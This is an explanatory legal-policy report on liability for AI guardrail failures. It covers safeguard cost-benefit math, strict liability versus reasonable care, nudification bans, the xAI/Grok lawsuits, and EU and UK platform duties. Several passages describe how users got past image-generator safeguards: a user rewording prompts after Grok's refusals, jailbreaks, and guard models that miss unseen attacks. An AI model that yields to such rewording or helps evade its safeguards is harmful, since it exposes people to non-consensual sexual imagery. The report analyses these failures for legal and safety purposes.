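Here p₀ is the yearly chance of the harm without the safeguard, p₁ is the yearly chance with it, and L is the harm in dollars. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year, the harm would be $50 million, and the yearly chance of harm without the safeguard is 10%.

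| Yearly chance with safeguard | Reduction | Value of safeguard | Value minus cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4% | 6 points | $3.0 million | +$1.0 million |
| 6% | 4 points | $2.0 million | 0 |
| 7% | 3 points | $1.5 million | −$0.5 million |

Leaving out the safeguard is negligent if it would cut the chance of injury to 4%, but reasonable if it would cut the chance only to 7%. Over-refusal should count against the safeguard, since a filter that blocks thousands of useful medical answers harms the people who needed them.

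Tests of guardrails are rarely precise enough to distinguish a 4% yearly chance of harm from a 7% chance. Suppose the yearly chance of harm is proportional to the attack success rate. If 8 of 20 test attacks get past the safeguard, the measured rate is 40%, which gives a yearly chance of 4%. But with only 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. The safeguard would then be worth between $1.9 million and $3.9 million, and a court could not be sure it was worth buying.

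A larger test would narrow that range, but it would not help if its attacks were unlike those the filter faces in use. In Young's tests, the guard model Qwen3Guard caught roughly 90% of harmful public prompts but only about a third of harmful unseen ones. In this example, a safeguard that caught 90% of attacks would be worth $4.5 million, and one that caught a third would be worth about $1.7 million. Opposing experts could therefore cite genuine tests of the same filter and reach opposite conclusions about negligence.

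The figures in the Raine case show how much the choice of tests could matter. A company that had seen only GPT-4o's perfect score on single prompts would conclude that another safeguard against self-harm instructions would add nothing, although the score of 73.5% in longer conversations would suggest that it could help a great deal. A reasonable company therefore has to choose both its tests and its safeguards carefully. A written safety case would at least record which tests it relied on and why.

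Using the formula also requires knowing the chance of harm without the safeguard. If that chance were 5% instead of 10%, every value in the example would halve, and the safeguard would no longer be clearly worthwhile.

### Strict liability, reasonable care or a safe harbour

Under pure strict liability, a court could skip this calculation, because the company would pay for the harm whether or not it had been careful. In the example, a company without the safeguard should expect to pay $5 million a year. If the safeguard cuts the chance of harm to 4%, the company's total cost, including the safeguard, falls to $4 million, so the company will buy it. If the chance falls only to 7%, the total rises to $5.5 million and the company won't. The negligence formula leads to the same choices, but under strict liability the company makes them using its own data, which are usually better than a court's.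 Victims also receive compensation even when no safeguard was worth its cost.

The law of design defects is less strict than this, because courts still weigh a design's risks against its benefits. In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed to settle at least the dispute over whether AI is a product or a service. Their AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers, Bloomberg Government reports.

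The main objection to strict liability is that it would make chatbots too cautious. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2025) cites law professor Leslie Kendrick's view that strict liability for harmful speech would also deter valuable speech. A company would pay damages for a harmful answer but receive only a small part of the benefit of a helpful one, so its cheapest option may be to refuse anything that sounds like a medical or mental health question, including questions from people with nobody else to ask.

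A reasonable-care standard reduces that pressure. It also fits the mathematical results on filters, which suggest that even an excellent company will sometimes fail. But the standard depends on judges and juries interpreting contested test results, and it can discourage companies from looking for problems. Henderson and colleagues worry that the law may reward developers who do not intervene. *Garcia* gives some support for that worry. In 2021, Google employees raised concerns about users reading too much into a model's words, and Google decided not to launch the model. Judge Conway treated those facts as grounds for inferring that Google knew the later product was defective, whereas a company that had never discussed the risk would have left no such evidence.

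This problem is worst for claims that require actual knowledge, such as aiding someone else's wrongdoing. Ordinary negligence also covers what a company should have known, so a developer can be liable for not testing. Courts could strengthen the incentive to test by treating a record of finding and fixing problems as evidence of care, and reserving the harshest inferences for companies that found a serious problem and ignored it.

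A safe harbour would go further and protect a company from some claims if its safeguards had passed specified tests. Companies would know in advance what they must do, and testing would reduce their legal risk instead of adding to it. But companies might build safeguards just to pass the tests. A safe harbour based on single prompts would have protected GPT-4o, and one based on public prompts would favour guard models that do badly on new prompts. The tests would need to include adaptive attacks and long conversations, and the protection would have to expire when a company changed its model or failed to fix a known weakness.

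Full immunity would also leave injured people without compensation whenever the test missed something. A better compromise is to treat a passed test as evidence of reasonable care that a plaintiff can rebut, for example by showing that the company already knew of a failure the test didn't cover. This gives companies a reason to test while letting courts correct for a bad test. But it gives plaintiffs less certainty than strict liability would.

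Strict liability is easier to defend when a model acts on its own, for example when an agent breaks into a stranger's computer. The victim had no dealings with the company and no way to take precautions, and liability is less likely to deter valuable speech. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would probably not help the widow in Florida, since the gunman carried out the attack himself. The draft is not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

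None of these rules will deter a company that cannot pay. Character.AI, once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported that month. In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, according to the company. Suppose a company's owners could lose at most $32 million, and a safeguard costing $2 million a year would cut the yearly chance of a $50 million harm from 10% to 4%. The safeguard would reduce the expected harm by $3 million a year, but it would save the owners only $1.92 million, so they would do better to leave it out. Requiring companies to carry enough insurance would reduce this gap, provided that insurers charged more for weaker safeguards.

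## What does the law require of tools that can make sexual images of real people?

Negligence and product liability law let a court decide, after someone is hurt, whether a company should have had a better guardrail. For sexual images of real people, legislatures have begun to set duties in advance. A law can require websites to remove such an image once someone reports it, forbid making it, or forbid offering a tool that can make it. Many of the disputes so far involve xAI, the developer of Grok. The company is challenging a Minnesota ban, defending several lawsuits and suing one of its own users.

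### Removing an image, making it and offering the tool

If the photo app generates a nudified picture of a colleague, a duty to remove requires nothing until somebody finds the picture online and reports it. The company that generated the picture could have no guardrails and still break no rule, as long as the website hosting it deletes it in time. Such a duty encourages guardrails only indirectly, because a website with its own generator will receive fewer reports if the generator refuses more often.

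A ban on making the image applies when the image is generated. A working refusal or filter prevents the violation, but if it fails, the company may be in breach. A ban on offering the tool applies earlier, since the company has to consider before launch what a determined user could get its product to do. Under either ban, whether the company has broken the law depends partly on how well its guardrails work.

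### The federal duty to remove

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law from May 2025, mainly addresses intimate images that someone has already published, including realistic computer-made ones. Once the person shown sends a valid written request, a covered platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process, so this duty did not yet apply when Grok's pictures flooded X that January. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it.

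Removing each image within the 48 hours allowed would have done little to contain that episode. At the rate the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated, Grok would have made about 545,000 more sexualised images in that time.

A platform is covered if it serves the public and mainly provides a forum for users' content, or if it regularly publishes or hosts intimate images shared without consent. X clearly qualifies, so it has to remove a reported picture even if its own chatbot posted it. A generator that only returns pictures to the person who requested them probably does not qualify, because it is not a forum. It would also have nothing to remove once the picture is on the user's phone. A generator with a public gallery would come much closer to qualifying.

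The Act also makes it a crime to knowingly publish such an image or threaten to publish one. This provision targets the person who shares the image, and a company whose software generated it automatically could deny knowing about it. Baldocchi notes in *Defective by Design* that the Act gives victims no damages.

The DEFIANCE Act would fill that gap. Victims could collect between $150,000 and $250,000 from people who knowingly produce or distribute sexually explicit forgeries of them, or who solicit and receive such forgeries. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 13 January 2026, but it still needed a House vote when Baldocchi wrote about it early that year. Unlike the removal duty, it would cover making a picture that nobody posts. But the word "knowingly" would make it much easier to use against the person who typed the request than against the company whose model made the image.

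### What Minnesota banned

Minnesota went further and regulated the tools. Its ban on AI nudification took effect on 1 August 2026, after state lawmakers voted 197 to 1 for it, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). A federal appeals court has since put the ban on hold.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting users nudify an image with it, or from nudifying one for them. It also bans advertising such a service. To nudify means to alter or generate an image so that it shows an "intimate part" that the original image of an identifiable person did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to the person depicted.

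The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the picture can sue separately for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

The act has one exemption, for tools that require the user's "technical skill", which means substantial individual skill and judgement in shaping the result. This protects ordinary photo-editing software, where a person makes most of the edits. It might also protect a generator so well guarded that only an expert could get a nude picture out of it, because the company could argue that its service requires technical skill. No court has considered that argument, and it would fail once somebody published a jailbreak that anyone could copy.

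The Minnesota law has no exception for consent or for a company that took reasonable care, which xAI describes as strict liability without a safe harbour. If people in Minnesota make 10,000 attempts to nudify someone and 0.5% succeed, the company faces penalties of up to $25 million for those 50 pictures. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% would reduce the maximum to $5 million, but only a perfect guardrail or removing the feature would bring the risk to zero. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* reports xAI's own example, in which a business whose users make 100,000 such images could owe up to $50 billion, though a court could impose far less.

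The act also does not change Section 230. This matters little for xAI, whose own model produces the pictures, but could matter more for an app store or a site that hosts other people's models, because the ban on letting users "access" or "download" a tool seems broad enough to cover them.

### xAI's free-speech challenge

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. It accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping fake nude images of people who did not consent. Its complaint is that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers far too much.

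Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and few laws survive it. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. If a law regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally, the state only has to show that the law serves a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the attorney general's office argued that the easier test applies because the ban regulates what a tool can do. It compared the ban with the federal law against tools for breaking copy protection, which courts have treated as regulating conduct. The comparison is imperfect because a program that breaks copy protection does the same thing whatever film is on the disc, whereas an image generator violates Minnesota's law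 only if the picture shows certain body parts.

The office also argued that xAI has no free-speech interest of its own, since its users create the pictures, and that it cannot assert those users' interests because it bans and sues the ones who nudify people. But xAI's users also include people making satire or editing their own photographs, and xAI has no conflict with them. Whether a model's output counts as speech is also disputed in the chatbot injury cases.

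xAI's argument about breadth is stronger. Minnesota's criminal code, from which the act takes its definition, counts the inner thigh, buttocks and breast as intimate parts, so a picture can qualify without nudity. The state accepts this at least in part. Its lawyers contrasted a competitive swimmer photographed in a Speedo with a fully clothed person whom software has put into one, and wrote that the ban covers only the altered picture.

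That reading would extend the law to many of Grok's bikini pictures, which a ban limited to nudity would miss. But it would also cover a shopper who uploads her own photograph to see how a swimsuit would look on her. On consent, the state argues that an adult who wants a nude picture can take one herself, but the shopper can't photograph herself in a swimsuit she doesn't own yet.

xAI also objects that the act has no exceptions for political, medical, artistic or journalistic images. One of its examples is a picture of two well-known politicians, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. The state replied that parody is exempt because a reasonable viewer would not believe it. This works for a crude cartoon, but a photorealistic picture is harder to classify, because a viewer may know that the wrestling match never happened and still think the bodies look real.

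The two sides also disagree about whether existing laws against sharing such images are enough. The state argued that those laws work only if somebody finds the picture, the website has a removal process and the police can identify the offender. It cited evidence that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them. It also argued that the harm begins when the picture is made. Three women told lawmakers that a man they trusted had nudified pictures of them and of dozens of others, and one of the women stopped going to work because she did not know where the pictures were. This is a good reason to regulate generation as well as sharing, though it may not justify a rule with no exceptions.

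xAI may lose even if some applications of the law are unconstitutional. It challenged the whole law before anybody had enforced it against the company, so it must show that the unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with the legitimate ones. The legitimate ones include blocking child sexual abuse material, which the First Amendment does not protect. The state pointed out that xAI gave no figures for how much lawful material the ban would block.

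A narrower law would be easier to defend. In Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that Minnesota's highest court showed lawmakers how to write one in 2020, when it upheld the state's law against sharing intimate images without consent. That law applied only to people who knew, or should have known, that the person shown had not consented. The Minnesota branch of the American Civil Liberties Union supported an early version of the nudification bill but opposed the final one, saying it did not balance free speech with remedies for victims.

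The Justice Department has partly sided with xAI over Minnesota's nudify ban. It told the court in August that the ban goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but it took no position on whether the judge should block the law (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

### What the courts have decided so far

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped Minnesota from enforcing the ban during the lawsuit. On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused. A company that wants such an order has to show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not repair later. xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which the judge took as a strong sign that it did not fear such harm. He also found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the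 State".

The ruling did not decide whether the law is valid. According to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026), the judge called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a summary of the court record, says that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October, the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold while it considers the case, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts usually consider the chance of success before granting such a request, so the order is a mildly good sign for xAI,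 but it reveals nothing about which arguments the judges found persuasive. The attorney general is the only defendant, so the hold may not stop victims from bringing their own suits under the act.

Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, suggests that the appeal may settle what state of mind makes an AI company liable. In 1959, the Supreme Court held that a city could not punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without proof that he knew what was in it. Otherwise, booksellers would sell only what they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books. Similarly, a company might make its image editor block harmless edits to avoid a $500,000 penalty. But unlike a bookseller, xAI runs the model that makes the pictures, and Minnesota's law is civil rather than criminal.

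eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reports that the ban had led xAI to change Grok in Minnesota before the September ruling, and that the judge took those changes into account. xAI also told the court that it can turn off editing features selectively. Compliance was therefore feasible, though some of the edits xAI disabled may have been harmless.

### Europe's ban

The European Union now bans nudification apps too. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. Lawmakers added it to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, through an amendment that also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

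The ban is easy to apply to an app sold for undressing people. For a general image editor, the outcome depends largely on how far the company's safeguards count in its favour, and the ban is so new that no regulator or court has tested this. If reasonable safeguards are enough to comply, regulators will have to judge whether a filter was good enough, using the same imperfect tests as a US court in a negligence case. If they are not, the ban will put the same pressure on companies to switch features off as Minnesota's ban does.

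European courts did not have to wait for the ban. In March 2026, an Amsterdam court had already issued an order against xAI.

### The suits against xAI

In the United States, most people who say Grok harmed them are relying on older law. Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator who has a child with Elon Musk, sued in New York in January 2026. She alleges that Grok made sexualised pictures of her, including one that showed her as a child, and made many more after promising to stop. According to Baldocchi, she argues that Grok is a defective product for which xAI is strictly liable. xAI sought to move her case to federal court and sued her in Texas, claiming that her New York suit broke X's user agreement.

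KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes the four plaintiffs in a proposed California class action that makes similar claims. Three had posted photographs on X in early January and found altered versions within days. The fourth alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor. xAI asked the judge to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and to send it to Texas, where X's terms require users to sue. The fourth plaintiff is not alleged to be an X user, so it is hard to see how those terms could bind her. The judge refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

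Other plaintiffs include three Tennessee teenagers, two Arkansas families and the British MP Jess Asato, who is suing in London. The city of Baltimore has sued under consumer protection law. The Minnesota attorney general's office noted that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. No court appears to have decided yet whether xAI is liable in any of these cases.

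Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects the Tennessee case to test Section 230. The Section 230 defence looks weak under the material contribution test, because the user supplied an ordinary photograph and Grok added whatever made the result unlawful. The plaintiffs can support their defective design claim with the Reuters tests, as evidence that a safer design was feasible.

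Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) describes an allegation that xAI detected abuse but did not pass on the evidence. The plaintiff, who accuses her stepfather of making thousands of images of her with Grok, says that xAI reported him to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material but sent only the original, innocent photograph. She also says that the company did not respond when police asked for the generated images and for information that would have identified him.

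### xAI's suit against a user

In July 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* describes the suit as apparently the first by an AI company against a user over its own system's output. xAI alleges that Harwood opened several accounts under false names and turned ordinary photographs into sexual images, and that when Grok refused at first, he kept changing his prompts until he got past its safeguards.

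xAI wants damages and a permanent ban on his use of its services. According to Techdirt, it also wants him to cover what his victims' lawsuits cost the company, as its terms of service require. To show that it takes abuse seriously, it says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the clearing house, which led to at least 244 arrests. Minnesota's lawyers cite much the same figures as proof that existing laws have not stopped the abuse. Both may be right, because a company can catch many offenders and still let through a great deal of material.

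The refusals show that a guardrail existed, but they also show that the system had detected what Harwood wanted, which limits how much they help xAI. If each reworded prompt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who can try 20 times has a 64% chance of getting a picture. Suspending the account after three refusals would cut that chance to 14%. Such a limit would have been less effective against Harwood, who used false names and could start again with a new account. A court would want to know how many refusals each account received and what xAI did about them.

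### Dividing responsibility between user and provider

A person who asks a tool for a nude picture of somebody else without that person's permission is responsible for it, however weak the guardrails were. The provider can also be responsible, because two parties can cause the same harm. The table compares how a provider might fare under Minnesota's ban and under a rule that requires only reasonable safeguards.

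| Situation | Minnesota's ban | Reasonable-safeguards rule |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no guardrail | Liable | Liable |
| Refusals, then success after simple rewording | Liable | Probably liable |
| Skilled new attack on well-tested safeguards | Possibly exempt | Probably not liable |
| Adult nudifies a picture of themselves | Liable | Not liable |

Minnesota's approach is better for apps built to undress people, because they have little legitimate use and a court should not have to study their filters. For general image editors, a reasonable-safeguards rule is fairer, but the company should have to prove that its safeguards were reasonable, since it has the logs and test results and the victim doesn't. It should also have to show what it did about repeated refusals. The standard can be strict for outright nudity, because blocking it affects ordinary users little. For swimwear, the standard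 should leave more room for consent and legitimate uses.

A provider with inadequate safeguards should pay the victim in full and then recover what it can from the user. xAI's claim against Harwood would fit that arrangement, as long as his victims do not have to wait for it to succeed. Many users could not pay for the harm they cause, and the company should bear that risk rather than the person in the picture, who could not have prevented the harm.

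## What do European and British platform rules require?

Platform rules in the European Union and Britain require a company to assess the risks of its service, take reasonable steps to reduce them and deal with complaints. Unlike Minnesota's ban, they mostly don't impose a penalty for each bad output, and a company can comply even if some harmful content gets through. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for websites that carry users' posts, so it is often unclear how they apply to text or pictures that a company's own model produces.

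### When a European host has to act

The main EU law is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024. Under the hosting exemption in Article 6, a service that stores information at a user's request is not liable for it until the service learns that the information is illegal. After that, the service keeps the exemption only if it quickly removes the information or blocks access to it. "Illegal" covers anything that breaks EU or national law, including libel.

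Article 16 sets out a procedure, called notice and action, for giving a host that knowledge. Every host must offer an easy electronic way to report content. A report should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location, usually a web address. If a careful host could recognise the illegality from the report without a detailed legal examination, the host counts as knowing about it. A report from someone shown in a nudified picture would often meet that test, but a report of a false accusation of theft often would not, because the host can't tell from the post whether the accusation is true.

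As with Section 230, a company without the exemption is liable only if the victim proves a claim under some other law.

The DSA adds heavier duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Under Articles 34 and 35, they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including risks from illegal content and risks to minors, elections and fundamental rights. They must also carry out an assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, and pay for independent audits.

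### The same chatbot in three settings

| Setting | Hosting exemption | Notice and action | Risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone chatbot, private answer | Unlikely | Probably does not apply | Only if the service is designated as very large |
| Chatbot's public reply on a social network | Doubtful | Applies to posts on the network | Apply if the network is very large |
| AI summary in a search engine | Doubtful | Uncertain | Apply if the search engine is very large |

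The exemption covers information that users provide, but a standalone chatbot's answer comes from the company's model. The company may still be a host for photographs that users upload or conversations they publish through a link. Notice and action works poorly for private answers because the person harmed often doesn't know the answer exists and has no web address to report. Deleting one answer also doesn't prevent the next.

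Whether a social network has the hosting exemption for a picture depends largely on who posts it. If someone makes a picture with Grok and posts it on X, the picture is the user's content, and X has the exemption until it learns that the picture is illegal. If the @Grok account posts the picture, X would have to argue that somebody outside the company provided it. In a 2011 case about eBay, the EU's highest court held that a host loses the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge or control of the content, and that helping sellers present or promote their offers could be enough. Generating the picture is a much more active role, so X's argument looks weak, though no court appears to have decided the question.

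The best guide so far for AI summaries is the Munich ruling that refused Google the exemption because the text was Google's own. Under the DSA, whether a search engine is a host is also decided case by case, so it is uncertain whether Article 16 applies.

These disputes over authorship largely do not affect the risk duties, because a very large service has to assess risks from its design and use whether a user or a model wrote the harmful content.

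### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

ChatGPT now has these heavier duties. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated under the Act, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

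The classification depends on ChatGPT's ability to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that a service counts as a search engine under the DSA if people can use it to search "in principle, all websites". ChatGPT has 159.1 million search users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the new duties to apply to ChatGPT's search function.

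It is unclear whether the heavier duties apply to answers that involve no search. A long conversation about suicide, like those in the Raine case, may involve no searches at all. The European Commission lists effects on minors and on users' mental well-being among the risks that designated services must assess, which supports a broad reading that includes such answers. OpenAI could reply that only risks from search count. The broad reading seems better, because otherwise the duties could change from one answer to the next in the same conversation. But a chatbot that had no web search and didn't let users publish anything would probably fall outside the heavier duties, however many users it had.

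### Labels on generated content

The EU's AI Act applies to generated content whether or not a platform carries it. Article 50 requires companies that supply generative systems to mark the text, images, audio and video those systems produce so that software can detect them as artificial. The marking must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. Standard editing that leaves the original substantially unchanged is exempt, so brightening a photograph needs no mark, but altering it to make the person in it appear nude would require one.

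Businesses that use such a system have a separate duty to tell viewers when a realistic picture, recording or video is a deepfake. The duty is lighter for works that are evidently artistic or satirical, and it does not apply to people acting for personal, non-professional reasons. Someone who posts a fake nude of a colleague out of spite therefore does not have to label it under Article 50, even if posting it is a crime.

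These duties began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. The EU's ban on nudification apps started on the same day. The Omnibus's longer delays, to December 2027 and August 2028, apply to high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

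A label helps most when the harm depends on deception, as with a fake endorsement in a fraudulent advertisement. It does little for the person in a fake nude, which can humiliate them even if every viewer knows it is fake. Nor does a label correct a false accusation. People who run open-weight models can often turn the marking off.

### Duties for the most capable models

The AI Act also regulates some models directly. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate others. Article 55 requires the developer to test such a model, including with adversarial attacks, to assess and reduce its systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft.

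These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. The code requires every covered developer to analyse four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also consider other risks, such as sexual images made without consent, but have more discretion over whether to treat them as systemic. The code therefore gives companies the most reason to strengthen the guardrails they already test hardest. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest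 that a model with strong guardrails on those subjects often has weaker ones on others.

### What Britain regulates, and what it leaves out

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. In *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for the British Parliament, Woodhouse (2026) expects full implementation by mid-2027. Ofcom, the regulator, explains in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) that AI content which users share with each other on these services has the same status as content made by a person.

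Private answers are different. Ofcom (2026) set out the limits on 3 February, after the public outcry over Grok.

| What the chatbot produces | Main duties under the Online Safety Act |
|---|---|
| Picture that a user shares with other users | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and remove it |
| Answer based on a search of several websites | Similar duties for search services |
| Pornographic picture shown to one user | Age checks |
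| Any other private answer without a search | None |

A chatbot that falls only in the last row could privately encourage a user to commit suicide without breaching the Act, although encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain.

*The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, questions whether the output of a chatbot inside a social network counts as regulated content if the provider controls the chatbot. The Act treats a bot as a user only if the provider does not control it, which could exclude posts from the @Grok account. But a person who tags @Grok is arguably using a tool to create a post, and the Act covers content that users make with automated tools. This reading fits the Act's purpose better, since other users see the post either way.

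Britain also defines illegal content more narrowly than the EU does, because its definition covers only content that amounts to a crime. Libel is not a crime in Britain, so the Act's illegal-content duties would not help Ann Hale, the falsely accused accountant, even if millions of people saw the accusation on a social network.

### The changes Parliament made in 2026

Sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime in Britain, and since 6 February 2026 it has also been a crime to create or request one without consent. The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, requires platforms and search services to deal with reported intimate images within 48 hours, the same limit as in the US TAKE IT DOWN Act (Osborne Clarke, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties*, 2026). It also makes it an offence to make or supply tools that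 generate child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes.

For private chatbot answers, the Act only gives ministers a power to make rules. Section 248 lets them extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to any internet service that can generate content with AI. They can apply these duties to all illegal AI content, including kinds for which social networks have lighter duties, and exempt some types of service. They must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they have already presented draft regulations.

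On 8 December, the British government began a seven-week consultation on gaps in the laws for AI chatbots. It plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027 (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*). The proposals also cover image generators and agents. Until the regulations take effect, providers of two chatbots with the same risks can have different duties because only one of the chatbots searches the web.

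Parliament first considered a harsher approach. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* reports that in March the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the House of Commons rejected the proposal in April but backed criminal liability for senior executives whose companies fail to remove intimate images. This duty is easier to meet than the one the Lords supported, because executives can make sure that staff delete a reported image but cannot guarantee that a model will never produce one.

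### The investigations of X over Grok

Both regulators opened cases against X in January 2026, while Grok was still producing sexualised pictures of real people.

| | European Commission | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 26 January 2026 | 12 January 2026 |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including before launching a major feature | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and remove it quickly |
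| Stage in early December | Open, apparently no final decision | Open, apparently no provisional decision |
| Penalty over Grok | None | None |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

The Commission relies on Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, and on Article 42, which requires X to send the Commission a report on the risks of a major new feature. Much of the case concerns what X did before launch. X added its "Edit Image" button on 23 and 24 December, about a week before requests surged. If it had not assessed how people might misuse Grok's image tools, it could be in breach however quickly it removed pictures afterwards. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches, including misleading blue check marks.

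Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) initially covered duties to protect both adults and children. Ofcom found that, under certain conditions, accounts without verified ages could open pornography that X was supposed to keep behind age checks. X fixed this immediately. On 14 October, Ofcom set aside the duties specific to children, without making a finding on them, to concentrate on illegal content. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and give X a chance to respond before it decides.

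When X said in January that it had restricted the @Grok account, Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but kept the case open. Later compliance does not excuse an earlier failure to assess the risk. But Ofcom cannot investigate the illegal images that people create with the standalone Grok service, which X's January restriction on edits did not cover either. Britain's data protection regulator may be able to fill part of this large gap, because it is examining whether X and xAI built in appropriate safeguards when they developed and released Grok.

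### Reducing risk and paying for each failure

Suppose an image editor receives a million requests a year for nude pictures of real people who have not consented, and its guardrails stop 99% of them. Each of the other 10,000 pictures could lead to a penalty under a law like Minnesota's. Under the DSA or the Online Safety Act, a company in scope might comply fully if it had measured the failure rate and taken every reasonable step to reduce it. A second company might let only 1,000 pictures through and still be in breach because it never assessed the risk.

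A duty to reduce risk therefore allows for imperfect filters, but a company can't use that imperfection as an excuse to stop improving. The European Commission applied the duty this way in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 3 December. Its preliminary view is that Meta committed a breach by not properly studying tactics that scammers used repeatedly, including AI-generated pictures of public figures, and not simply by letting scam advertisements through. It also found that the risk stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual assessments, while Meta failed to detect fake accounts that posted scams in bulk. The Commission did not need to decide whether Meta's software had written any of the advertisements' text, which determined the result in American cases over similar advertisements.

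The same reasoning would require a company to test its guardrails against the attacks people actually use, record which ones succeed and fix recurring weaknesses. The company would find it hard to defend a published jailbreak that still worked a year later, but it would probably not be in breach if it fixed a new one within days.

Liability for each output has two advantages over this approach. It gives a company a financial reason to keep improving even after a regulator is satisfied, and it can compensate victims. Fines go to public funds, and although Article 54 of the DSA lets users of a service claim compensation for losses caused by a breach, the person in a fake picture may never have used the service. The drawback is that, like any strict liability, it pushes companies towards over-refusal. The two approaches can work together, with regulators checking a company's precautions and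 courts compensating the people those precautions failed to protect.

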